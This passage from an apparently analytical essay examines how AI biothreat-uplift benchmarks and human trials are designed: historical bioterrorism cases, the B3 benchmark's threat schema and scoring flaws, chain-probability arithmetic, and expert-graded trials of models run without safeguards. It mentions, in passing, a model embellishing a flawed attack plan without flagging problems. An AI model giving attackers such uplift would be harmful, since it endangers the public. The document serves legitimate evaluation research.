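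The attempts are also not independent, because many come from the same group. Aum's attempts shared leaders, staff and facilities, so whatever made one fail probably affected the next. If ten failures came from two groups, and each group's five attempts were bound to succeed or fail together, there would in effect be only two observations, and the upper limit on the success rate would be about 78%. Binder's wider data have the same problem. One group was responsible for 22 of the 24 events China reported over the whole period, and all 22 were in 1998.

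Separate groups also influence one another, partly through public discussion of the threat. Egert recounts that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy head of al-Qaeda, said his organisation had considered biological weapons because its enemies kept repeating how easy they were to make. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that American talk about how easy the weapons were to make was a trick to waste terrorists' time. How many groups try to make biological weapons, and which ones, therefore depends partly on what earlier groups did and what experts said.

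Terrorist organisations may rarely attempt biological attacks because they prefer other weapons, as much as because such attacks are difficult. Egert argues that they weigh the time, cost and uncertainty of a biological weapon against explosives they already know how to use. If he is right, some capable groups never tried, and their absence from the record is not evidence that they would have failed.

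Finally, nobody in the four cases had help from an AI model. The Rajneeshees and Aum also had nothing like today's internet, so their results cannot be used to estimate the success rate with or without AI in an uplift comparison.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a weapons programme's success depends heavily on intangible factors such as management, the organisation of work and the social environment. She finds that these factors also constrain small programmes, including Aum's, and thinks that secrecy makes the constraints worse because it stops people from sharing what they know.

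Her explanation rests on tacit knowledge. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, she separates know-how that people could put into words, but usually pass on in person, from know-how that they cannot articulate and can transfer only through long collaboration. Written protocols leave out both. She cites, for example, a bird flu experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and was published as an eight-page article. Even the American and Soviet programmes suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved work between their own sites and teams.

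Kathleen Vogel, her closest collaborator, makes the related criticism that government analysts assessing the threat concentrate on materials and equipment and neglect the social conditions in which people make them work. Because the two scholars have worked together and draw on much of the same history, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent researchers would be.

Others think technology is removing these barriers. Egert quotes Daniel Gerstein, a former senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, who wrote in 2015 that cheaper and more widely available biotechnology had left the world "one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack. Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable, admires Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book but asks whether its claims will hold for new gene-editing methods, and how anyone would know. She wants researchers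 to find out which skills each new tool still requires and which it makes unnecessary.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, in George Mason University's (2024) summary, that new technologies, including AI, do not overcome the barrier because they create problems that take new expertise to solve. This argument was strong for earlier tools, but it is weaker for AI because AI can supply some of that expertise. A laboratory robot, for example, has to be programmed. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model made errors in the robot's programming language but consistently fixed them in one try once it had the error messages.

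Other results from the same benchmark fit her view better. Models did best on tasks with well-documented procedures and worst on the one task that had no published method. This is roughly what one would expect if models learn only what people have written down. AI might therefore do more to reduce the need for tacit knowledge that people could put into words than for tacit knowledge they could not.

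*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) also emphasises that someone who has the information still needs such things as specialist training, equipment and materials. It cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access, and it found no study linking information from a language model to success in the later stages of an attack. Laboratory trials have since begun to measure part of that link.

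The organisational half of the argument is harder to apply to AI. A model cannot make a paranoid leader trust his scientists. But if it could replace some of the specialists, an option none of the historical programmes had, an attacker would have a smaller team to recruit, manage and keep secret.

### Whether the cases can settle the dispute

Past attacks are consistent with both worry and scepticism about AI uplift. Aum had money, scientists and several years, and its biological programme still failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees this as evidence that resources cannot replace tacit knowledge and good organisation. Someone worried about AI can reply that Aum lacked a patient expert to consult when things went wrong, and that a model might now fill that role. The anthrax letters do not settle the question either. If Ivins sent them, an experienced specialist succeeded where Aum's less experienced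 staff had failed. This supports the importance of experience but does not show whether a model could substitute for it.

The possible explanations also outnumber the cases. By Egert's count, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework has three factors inside a programme, such as management style, and five outside it, such as foreign help and political priority. Even if each factor could take only two values, there would be 256 combinations, and she studies five programmes. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, regrets that the book has no table comparing all the cases factor by factor. Such a table would make the argument easier to follow, but five cases are too few to separate the effects of eight factors.

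The Soviet programme is especially hard to draw lessons from. Hymans asks how such a badly organised programme accomplished anything at all, and suggests that its size may have protected scientists from interference by Moscow. Montgomery thinks its disappointing results with genetic engineering are a poor test of whether the technology could produce new weapons, because the programme had so many problems, and a better-run one might have got more out of the same tools.

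The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. The Rajneeshee poisonings showed that a small group without a weapons programme can make hundreds of people ill, and Aum's failure showed that money and science degrees do not guarantee a working weapon. But the present dispute is about how much AI changes the odds for people of a given skill, and the historical record contains no comparison that could settle it.

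### How history reaches a benchmark

Historical cases influence a test mostly through its threat model. Liu and colleagues recommend, as a design principle, that threat models draw on past bioterrorist attempts, for which they cite the University of Maryland's data, and on abilities that new technology might create. Including new abilities is a sensible precaution, since a designer who relied only on the database would prepare for attacks like those of the past.

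History also affects which attackers a test represents. Ackerman and colleagues include low-skilled attackers in their bacterial benchmark because such people are more likely than experts to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model's help and can still do substantial harm. They rely here on an earlier review by Binder and Ackerman. Binder's figures offer some support, showing that non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills and that only one of the 12 individuals who each killed five or more people is known to have had an advanced education. However, all 12 had criminal motives, and more than three-quarters of the people in the database pursued or used chemical agents, so these cases are weak evidence about biological terrorism.

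Past cases influence the wording of individual questions. Ackerman and colleagues used existing threat assessments, including a statistical study of past incidents, to draft their threat schema, the structured list of activities from which they derived questions. They then gave their question writers short prompts for ideas that often referred to earlier bacterial weapons work or to similar processes in ordinary biotechnology. One of their published sample questions is about the Rajneeshee case. The prompts probably made the questions more realistic, but they may also have steered writers towards the cases historians know best.

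Gary Ackerman helped create the Maryland database and leads the team behind the bacterial benchmark. His work on both brings expertise to the benchmark. However, agreement between the two does not independently confirm either, because the same mistaken belief about how attackers behave could have shaped both.

The benchmark by Ackerman and colleagues tests for help with bacterial weapons, but Binder's database contains no attack or attempt with a living organism since 2011. Such attacks are still worth testing for because a single success could be far worse than the toxin cases that dominate the recent data. But the designers can't take the details of such an attack from recent incidents, so they have to work them out from older cases, ordinary microbiology and their own reasoning about what an attacker would need to do.

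## Deducing test questions from the steps of an attack

The designers of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) mostly deduced what an attack would require and what someone attempting each part would ask an AI model. Ackerman and colleagues describe the resulting list of activities and the first questions in the earliest of three papers on the benchmark. At least one AI developer uses a coarser version of this method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that tests models with requests for sensitive information at five stages, from ideation to release.

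### Faults in earlier tests

Ackerman's team wanted to correct three faults in earlier tests: unconnected questions, a single kind of attacker and too narrow a focus on biology.

The questions in benchmarks such as WMDP cover many topics but aren't linked to the tasks of an attack, so the total score can mislead. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that answers only 25% of the questions correctly, but whose correct answers amount to fairly comprehensive instructions for one weapons task. Its score would make it look weak. Questions can also overlap. If 20 questions out of 100 depend on the same skill, a model that acquires that skill could gain 20 points.

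They also compare two imaginary models on a 100-question test. Model 1 answers 40 questions correctly and model 2 answers 50, so model 2 looks more dangerous. They then sort the questions into ten groups of ten, each measuring a different aspect of risk. Model 1 gets four right in every group. Model 2 gets everything right in five groups, including accuracy and novelty, but nothing right in the other five, which include potential damage and uplift, so it is no longer obvious which model is the greater risk.

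One criticism is that a small extremist cell and a state laboratory need different things from a model. The cell might need help with basics that the state laboratory already knows. Ackerman and colleagues think WMDP leans towards sophisticated threats. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that evaluators often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes that they specify six attributes of the attacker before testing, including prior knowledge, money and time.

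An attacker also has to choose a target, avoid the police and decide whether to attempt a biological attack at all. Ackerman's team wants tests to cover these decisions because access to a model could make someone more confident and therefore more willing to try. The team says models gave large amounts of operational help in its earlier experiments. It cannot describe those experiments for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders cannot weigh this evidence.

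*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes most tests for checking whether answers are correct rather than whether they improve on a search engine, and many for asking about safer substitutes instead of the bacteria historically associated with weapons. A model may have learned more or less about the real agents than about the substitutes, so questions about the substitutes could understate or overstate what it knows about the real agents. B3 names real agents, but this is less hazardous than it would be in a multiple-choice test because B3 has no answer key.

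### From 27 elements to 1,010 prompts

The team drafted a list of activities from published work and its own experience, and ten biosecurity experts reviewed it for gaps and mistakes. The experts' past and present employers included the FBI, US intelligence and university departments of medicine and microbiology. The schema has 27 elements in nine categories and covers activities from deciding to seek a biological weapon to avoiding discovery. Ackerman and colleagues call it a schema rather than a chain because an attacker could take alternative paths or return to an earlier activity.

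For each element, the same ten experts then listed the tasks that would be essential or useful to an attacker, marked which were which, and estimated how much a language model could help with each. The team told them to leave out tasks common to many kinds of terrorism and to concentrate on requirements likely to stay the same for at least five years. After the team merged duplicates, 117 tasks remained. Only vetted users can see the full list, because it might help someone plan an attack.

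Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote the queries, which are questions an attacker might ask while working on a task. At least three people wrote queries for each task, and five did so for tasks where the ten experts expected AI to help most. The extra writers probably improved coverage of the most worrying tasks. But assigning them this way relied on a guess about where AI would help, and if the guess was wrong, B3 has fewer questions on tasks where models help unexpectedly.

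The writers produced 2,991 queries, about 26 per task, and the team cut them to 1,361. Reviewers removed queries that were incomprehensible or that a person could easily answer without AI, and merged those that were substantially the same. They set aside questions about terrorism in general for other tests and saved some very specific requests for the later prompt-writing stage. The paper does not report how many queries each filter removed.

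Setting aside the general questions reduces B3's overlap with other benchmarks, but it fits poorly with the complaint about biology-only tests. A model that helps someone avoid the police also helps with a biological attack, and B3 now measures less of that help.

Acquisition and production account for 40% of the remaining queries, while the smallest category accounts for 2%. These shares depend on how many tasks the experts listed and how many questions the writers thought of. A simple average over the queries would therefore give some categories far more weight than others, though nobody had judged those categories to be that much more important.

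A prompt is the exact text that testers give to a model, and one query may need several prompts. For *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts through web-based writing, red teaming and a search of existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates, prompts that would not reveal uplift and prompts that failed general quality checks, which left 1,010.

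The team calls a prompt diagnostic of uplift if someone using ordinary search tools could not easily answer it. A prompt could qualify for any of four reasons:

- The information might not be on the web.
- The question needed more analysis than simple searches allow.
- Finding the full answer would take a long time, possibly several hours.
- A search had produced an inaccurate answer.

This filter handles the baseline problem better than WMDP, but it shows only that a question is hard for a person with a search engine. The four reasons also imply different amounts of uplift, since a determined attacker would presumably gain less from saving an afternoon than from learning something unavailable elsewhere. A novice may also get stuck on questions that a practised searcher finds easy, so the filter could discard some of the questions on which a model would help novices most.

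### The one-model pilot

Ackerman and colleagues tried B3 on one openly available model, which they do not name because it refused so few requests. They had taken steps to reduce refusals to get as many answers as possible to rate, and the model refused 8.1% of the prompts. After they removed the refusals and the nonsensical answers, including a few in which the model had misread the name of a bacterium, 942 responses remained.

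Fifteen specialists in microbiology, biosecurity or covert operations each rated 200 to 400 responses for accuracy, completeness and hazard on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper calls the hazard scale "safety", although a higher score means more danger. The team discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median, and reports that this changed the medians by less than 2%.

The model's answers were mostly accurate but incomplete, averaging 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for hazard. Ackerman and colleagues set a threshold of 6 for cautious users of the benchmark and 8 for those willing to accept more risk. Only 10% of the answers reached the lower threshold on accuracy, completeness and hazard together, and 1% reached the higher one. The team concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk.

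The conclusion depends on how the ratings are combined. Counting answers that are either hazardous or both accurate and complete raises the share at the lower threshold from 10% to 47.6%. The specialists also rated one reply at a time, whereas an attacker could ask follow-up questions, which are most likely to help when an answer is incomplete.

The pilot had no human comparison group, so the team inferred uplift from high ratings on prompts that search engines had handled badly. The team broke the results down by category of activity and by the reason for including each prompt, but not by kind of attacker, so the published scores still have the second fault the team found in earlier tests.

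Some figures in the third paper are inconsistent. The overall result of 47.6% should fall within the range of the nine category results, but those run from 76% to 94%. These category results are close to the ones for accuracy alone, so the calculation may have left out completeness. The paper also reports that 10.1% of responses were above the lower limit on a combined risk score, but its count of 124 would be 13% of 942.

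The formula for that risk score seems to contain a misprint. It has two main parts, 5 × hazard and (accuracy × completeness) ÷ 2, each with a maximum of 50. The printed formula multiplies them, which would allow a score as high as 2,500 before adjustments for novelty and other factors. The reported average of 33 and the limits of 55 and 70 make sense only if the parts are added. These problems may only be reporting errors, but another team would have to resolve them before reusing the method.

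### Multiplying the steps

Good answers to separate questions do not necessarily make an attack succeed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes tests based on threat chains for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In every domain, at least 19% of ratings were at expert level, and at least 96% of red teams had one or more conversations that met the study's standard. Yet the likelihoods of delivering a biological weapon and of causing mass casualties with it were below the study's thresholds.

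Liu and colleagues recommend matching a benchmark's tasks to the steps of a path to harm, so that testers can combine the results into an estimate for the whole path. If an attack has n necessary steps, the chance of completing them all is:

P(success) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

Sᵢ means that step i succeeds, and the vertical bar means "given". Each probability is therefore the chance that a step succeeds for someone who has completed all the steps before it.

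Suppose an attack has ten steps and a person without AI has a 0.8 chance of completing each one, given success at the earlier steps. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a model raised the chance at each step to 0.9, the overall chance would more than triple, to about 35%.

The same arithmetic shows that which of the two imaginary models, scoring 40 and 50, is more dangerous depends on what the user can already do. Suppose each group of ten questions represented a necessary step, and the share of correct answers were the chance of completing it. Someone who relied entirely on model 1 would succeed about one time in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰), while someone who relied entirely on model 2 would never succeed, because it is useless for five of the steps. But a person who could already do those five steps would succeed every time with model 2 and only about 1% of the time with model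 1.

Treating a test score as a probability is a large but common assumption. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail rates and treat those rates as calibrated probabilities. A model that correctly answers 40% of the questions about a step might get someone through it every time, if those are the answers that matter, or never, if one wrong answer ruins the work. Ackerman's team sensibly does not multiply its category results. In one category, no response reached the lower threshold on all three ratings, so the product would be zero.

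### Forgotten steps and forgotten routes

Suppose the designers of the ten-step test overlooked an eleventh step, which people complete only 5% of the time with or without AI. Tacit knowledge could be such a step, if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about its importance. The true chance of success would then be 0.5% without the model and 1.7% with it, so the estimates of 11% and 35% would both be twenty times too high. The ratio would still be correct, but the difference would shrink from 24 percentage points to just over one.

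The ratio would also be wrong if the model helped with the overlooked step. If it raised the chance of completing that step from 5% to 50%, the true chance of success with AI would be about 17%, 32 times the chance without it. The designers would have overestimated the chance of a successful attack and badly underestimated how much the model increased it.

Omitting a route makes the estimates too low. Suppose a person without AI could reach the same end by a route the designers missed, with a 30% chance of success. That is nearly three times the 11% estimate, and someone who could try both routes independently would succeed about 38% of the time. Since a schema may omit both steps and routes, testers cannot treat an estimate based on it as an upper or lower limit.

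Nobody can prove that a schema is complete. The same ten experts looked for gaps in B3's schema and then listed the tasks, so anything none of them knew about is probably missing from both.

A second group of experts could partly check whether a list of tasks is complete, using a method ecologists have for estimating animal populations. If each group independently listed 100 tasks and 80 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 100 × 100 ÷ 80 = 125. The two lists together contain 120 different tasks, so about five would be missing. However, experts who have read the same case histories will tend to overlook the same tasks, so their lists would overlap too much and the estimate of missing tasks would be too low.

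Computer security specialists keep catalogues of attackers' methods, such as MITRE ATT&CK. Zhang points out that these catalogues lag behind new methods because they describe observed behaviour. But defenders can at least add a method once someone has used it, while designers of biological tests rarely have an observed attack to work from.

B3 deliberately covers only bacteria and leaves out language models connected to automated laboratories or to specialised software for designing proteins and viruses. Asking experts to list tasks that would stay stable for five years makes the benchmark last longer, but it steers them away from routes that new technology might open. Ackerman and colleagues can at least revise one part of the schema without rebuilding the rest. They also say that setting out the schema explicitly lets other researchers criticise it, although the public version omits the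 full task list and the details of four categories. Withholding these details is reasonable, but it means fewer people can look for gaps.

### Steps that depend on one another

The chain formula allows for dependence between steps, because each probability is conditional on success in the earlier ones. Testers ignore this dependence if they measure each step on a new group of people and multiply the average success rates. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and half of all attackers always complete every step while the other half complete each step 60% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 80%, and multiplying the ten averages gives 11%. But the skilled half always succeed, so the true rate is just over 50%.

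Attackers can also retry failed steps. If a person has a 0.8 chance of completing each step and can make one more independent attempt after a failure, the chance per step rises to 0.96, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 11% to about 66%. A test that allows only one attempt could therefore greatly underestimate a patient attacker. However, real failures can use up money or material, and whatever caused the first failure may well cause the second.

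### The 2008 dispute over bioterrorism risk

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced similar problems when it tried to estimate the risk of bioterrorism. It completed its first assessment in January 2006, according to the National Academies. Its analysts used event trees, diagrams that branch at each stage of an attack, with a probability on every branch. Specialists supplied the probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions.

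DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method. Its *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) lists mathematical and statistical mistakes, unnecessarily complicated models and far more detail than the data could support. Excessive detail is a danger in any long chain because the errors multiply. If testers multiplied estimates for 27 elements and each was 5% too high, the result would be nearly four times too high.

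The committee's more basic objection was to how the assessment represented terrorists. It argued in a draft report that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input" (quoted in DHS's 2008 technical review of the draft). Terrorists watch a country's defences and change their plans, so an analyst should work out what they would choose from their aims and options. The committee advised in the draft against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

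In a hypothetical example, attackers have two routes, each with a 20% chance of success, and specialists expect half the attackers to take each. A new defence cuts the first route's chance to 2%. If the analysts still assume an even split, the average chance of success falls from 20% to 11%. If the attackers notice the defence and all take the second route, it stays at 20%.

DHS replied that its specialists had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternative assumed that attackers knew which choices would do the most harm. Even the US government, after a decade of modelling such attacks, could not always predict their consequences. DHS argued that an analyst would need to know what terrorists expected to happen, and that nobody had data on that.

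DHS also disputed the committee's verdict on the method. Two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, polled specialists for DHS and found that they disagreed about whether event trees are suited to analyzing terrorism. A simpler analysis that DHS had run in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of its threat ranking. DHS accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said it had not affected the results.

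DHS was defending its own work, and the agreement between its two analyses is weaker support than it seems, because the same department ran both and could have made the same mistake about what terrorists want. But its objection to treating attackers as all-knowing is strong, because an analyst who assumes they always find the best route will overestimate many of them. In its public response, DHS promised to include all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

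Both sides' arguments apply to AI benchmarks. B3's designers fixed in advance which tasks to cover and how many questions to ask about each, whereas attackers can respond to a developer's safeguards. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the 124 most dangerous responses to guide further training and rerun the benchmark before each release. If the training taught the model to refuse the prompts that produced those responses, its score would improve even if it still answered similar questions outside the benchmark. The developer would need new prompts to check whether it did.

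AI may also weaken DHS's reply to the committee. DHS assumed that terrorists would lack sophisticated analysis of their options, but a capable model might supply some of it. B3 partly covers this possibility because its schema includes the decisions about whether to use a biological weapon and what to aim for.

Ackerman and colleagues planned a red-teaming exercise to look for routes outside the schema, using scenarios and players of different skill levels. The players can change their plans when they meet obstacles, which a fixed list of questions cannot capture, but they can find only the routes they think of.

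## Experts standing in for attackers

Nobody can recruit real attackers for a test, so experts take their place. The experts imagine what an attacker would ask a model, grade plans that nobody will carry out, and estimate how likely an attack is. An expert who is good at one of these tasks may be poor at the others.

### Imagining what an attacker would ask

Ackerman and colleagues openly assume that researchers who have studied terrorists' tactics and operations can "reasonably emulate" an attacker's thinking. The non-specialists who stood in for less skilled attackers and wrote queries for B3 were competent graduate students or similar people, including a doctoral candidate in criminology and terrorism and a master's student in nonproliferation and terrorism studies.

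A researcher who has read many case histories plausibly knows what past attackers worried about, and a student who has never studied biology may ask a basic question that would not occur to a microbiologist. But these students knew terrorism as an academic subject. One published sample question asks which weapons of mass destruction terrorist groups have historically favoured. An attacker might want to know that, but it sounds more like a question for a university seminar.

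The students could also draw ideas from the team's prompts, which came from the experts' notes on each task. A novice working alone has no such prompts and may not know what to ask next, so B3 could overstate how much a model would help a beginner.

Attackers' stronger motives could also make them more persistent. The team suggested that writers produce about 5 to 15 questions per task, whereas an attacker who gets a useless answer can rephrase the question for weeks or switch to another model. But strong motives can impair judgement. Someone devoted to a bad plan may ignore a correct warning and keep asking for help with details.

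Evaluators also disagree about how much skill a novice has. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* defines a non-expert as someone with minimal training in a relevant science. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For its study of the Beam model, the AI company Reflection chose people with no more than an undergraduate education, in subjects outside science and engineering. A model might help one of these groups far more than another. Past cases are little help in deciding which group to test, because Binder could not establish the education of most people in his database.

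Experts may also focus on the wrong kind of difficulty. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* argues that many American assessments dwell on narrow technical details and neglect broader social and scientific factors. B3 partly avoids this because its writers included terrorism specialists and its schema covers operational decisions. But question writers do not have to deal with a suspicious leader or a colleague who has stopped cooperating, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that such problems were a major cause of setbacks in real programmes.

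AI developers could partly check how well experts emulate attackers by comparing the questions experts invented with what suspicious users typed. Developers have records of those users' requests, including requests from the five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The comparison would miss anyone the developers failed to detect, and some of the suspicious users may have been doing legitimate research.

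### Early plan-grading studies

Plan-grading studies rest on the assumption that a specialist can tell from reading a plan whether it would work.

Peppin and colleagues review the first of these studies, in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used language models to plan an attack in 2023. The researchers who ran it concluded that models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet, so they could not tell how much the models had helped.

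In 2024, RAND recruited 45 people with varying experience of biology and language models, and randomly assigned groups of them to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model. The plans written with a model did not score significantly higher. Since participants worked in groups, RAND had far fewer than 45 plans to compare. Participants also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

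OpenAI's 2024 study was larger, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. It compared internet access alone with internet access plus a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it.

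A result that is not significant can still hide a real effect. Suppose a study puts 50 people in each group, and individual grades have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then:

2 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.4 points

The difference would have to reach about 0.8 points to be statistically significant, and a study of this size would miss a true difference that large about half the time. RAND and OpenAI had reasonable evidence that the models of the time did not greatly improve people's plans, but they could not rule out a modest improvement.

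The early studies were also not fully independent of one another. Peppin and colleagues point out that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in most of them, including RAND's and OpenAI's. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Deloitte then graded an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. If the contractor's specialists misjudged which steps were hard, the same mistake could have affected several companies' results.

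### Anthropic's trials with Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic ran two trials of its model Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctoral-level training but no experience of weapons or biodefence. Both trials used a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

In the protocol trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus already described in print. Graders used a 96-point marking scheme that listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would supposedly ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet.

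The score improved, but even the best protocol had two critical failures. If the graders were right about what counts as critical, every protocol would have failed, with or without AI, and both success rates that define uplift, p₁ and p₀, would be zero. The average number of failures can still show progress before anyone succeeds, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable. But the company acknowledges that even a perfect written protocol would be hard to carry out.

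Comparisons between models in the trial are uncertain. People using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures in a previous trial, fewer than those using its successor, Opus 4.6. This may not mean Opus 4.6 was worse, because the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and each model had only about ten users.

The scenario trial relied even more on judgement. Ten participants had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological event with Mythos Preview, and several outside experts graded each plan. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if the model had substantially improved it and it could credibly be carried out, but the graders found none. The best plans had technical gaps, and in some cases the model had added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without flagging the problem.

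Anthropic does not describe a comparison group that worked without the model in the scenario trial. To judge how much the model had improved a plan, a grader had to imagine what the same biologist would have written without it. The graders also compared the results with those of earlier models, which can show progress between models but not how much any of them helps beyond what the internet already provides.

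Anthropic separately asked more than a dozen specialists to play the attacker and rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the biology experts gave a 3, and no one gave a 4, the rating for insights that few experts could provide. Most of the specialists judged their plans to have only narrow gaps, but they had helped to write those plans.

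Several specialists also thought the model helped most in areas where they knew least. One warned that this might be partly because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. If so, an expert who rates the model's help with an unfamiliar subject may be rating how convincing its answers sound.

Anthropic acknowledges that its assessments depend increasingly on subjective judgement, because its best models score near the top on many of the tests with objective answers. It concluded that a later model, Mythos 5, had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. An outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, recommends larger evaluations with people and independent assessments of the risk. Larger trials would reduce the effect of chance, and independent assessors would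 reduce the conflict of interest, but both would still depend on experts to judge which plans could work.

### Reflection's study of Beam

Reflection planned to release Beam openly, so it wanted to know whether Beam would help an attacker more than a model that people could already download. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a study in which ten novices used Beam and ten used a rival open model, Kimi K3. The novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus in a laboratory, and could use only the model they were given.

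Nemesys Insights, the firm where Gary Ackerman and several of B3's other authors work, built the marking scheme with two outside specialists. The scheme had 14 weighted items and gave extra credit to plans that got further through the sequence of stages. The designers left out several key items so that the scheme would not help an attacker. One expert then used it to mark every plan.

The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. If this person had swapped groups with a Beam user who scored zero, and both scores had stayed the same, the averages would have been about 6.0 for Beam and 1.0 for Kimi. Reflection calls the result evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, but one participant's score is too little evidence for that claim.

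Reflection also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The study had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift directly. The many zeros are some evidence against uplift, because a model cannot have raised the score of someone who ended with nothing. But the person who scored 56 might have scored zero without Kimi K3, or might have done well anyway. One high score among ten users is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. A rate near the top of that range would be alarming if high scores meant the plans would work.

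### What "viable" means when nobody tries the plan

These studies used increasingly detailed marking schemes, which make grades more consistent and let outsiders see what the graders valued. The grades are still expert judgments rather than observations of attacks. An expert decided that each of Anthropic's 18 critical failures would make a plan fail, and experts chose the weights for Reflection's 14 items. Reflection's scheme also lets a client change the weights, so the same plan could receive a different score.

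Graders can reject an unusual plan that would have worked, or pass a conventional one that would fail because of something nobody wrote down. Even a low error rate could matter a lot if workable plans are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plans would work, and that graders judge 90% of each kind correctly. They would pass 9 workable plans and 99 unworkable ones, so only about 8% of the plans they passed would work.

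The 90% figure is invented because nobody knows the graders' real accuracy, and agreement between graders would not reveal it. Researchers could measure the same graders' error rate on harmless procedures by having them judge written protocols that technicians then follow, though the rate might be different for dangerous work.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* criticizes earlier studies for lacking well-defined criteria and proposes explicit ones. For example, a model's instructions should be as accurate, clear and deep as those of a teacher with a doctorate, and the scenario should involve at least 100 casualties. Another criterion requires that the model's help lead a given share of users to succeed in making and using a weapon. Researchers cannot observe that share by studying written answers, so an expert has to estimate it.

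### Estimating the risk of an attack

People who rely on experts to estimate risk assume that the experts can turn what they know into a sound probability. A virologist may know exactly how a procedure fails and still have no idea how many people will attempt it.

Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, surveyed 59 specialists in fields such as biology, public health and national security. The survey asked them to estimate the chance that a biological attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. Participants answered anonymously, reviewed one another's answers and could then change their own. The answers ranged from 1% to 100% and averaged 57.5%. Participants with a background in biology tended to give lower estimates, and baby boomers tended to give higher ones than members of Generation X.

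The average does not show this disagreement. A government that believed the lowest answer would adopt very different policies from one that believed the highest, and each could cite a qualified specialist. Ackerman co-wrote the survey, so he has known for a decade how widely experts differ.

Published records appear to show no attack of that size in the decade after the survey. If so, anyone who answered 100% was wrong, but an answer of 57.5% still left a 42.5% chance of no such attack. One decade without an attack is too little evidence to tell whether 1% or 40% was the better estimate.

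Newer studies break the estimate into parts so that others can see where experts disagree. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides the risk into six quantities, from how many people have the resources and intent for an attack to how many might die in one. A critic can then dispute one number without rejecting the whole estimate. The paper draws on case studies, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews.

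Breaking an estimate into parts does not make the parts accurate. Suppose an analyst multiplies six numbers, each of which could easily be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of up to about 15 (3^√6). If one expert supplies all six numbers and is too pessimistic about each, the errors compound, and the product could be 729 times too high (3⁶).

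### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Another approach is to ask experts to predict something that researchers will soon measure. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, and how their estimates would change if models reached certain abilities or developers adopted certain safeguards. Those answers were hard to check, but a 2025 laboratory trial later gave the institute a result it could use to score forecasts.

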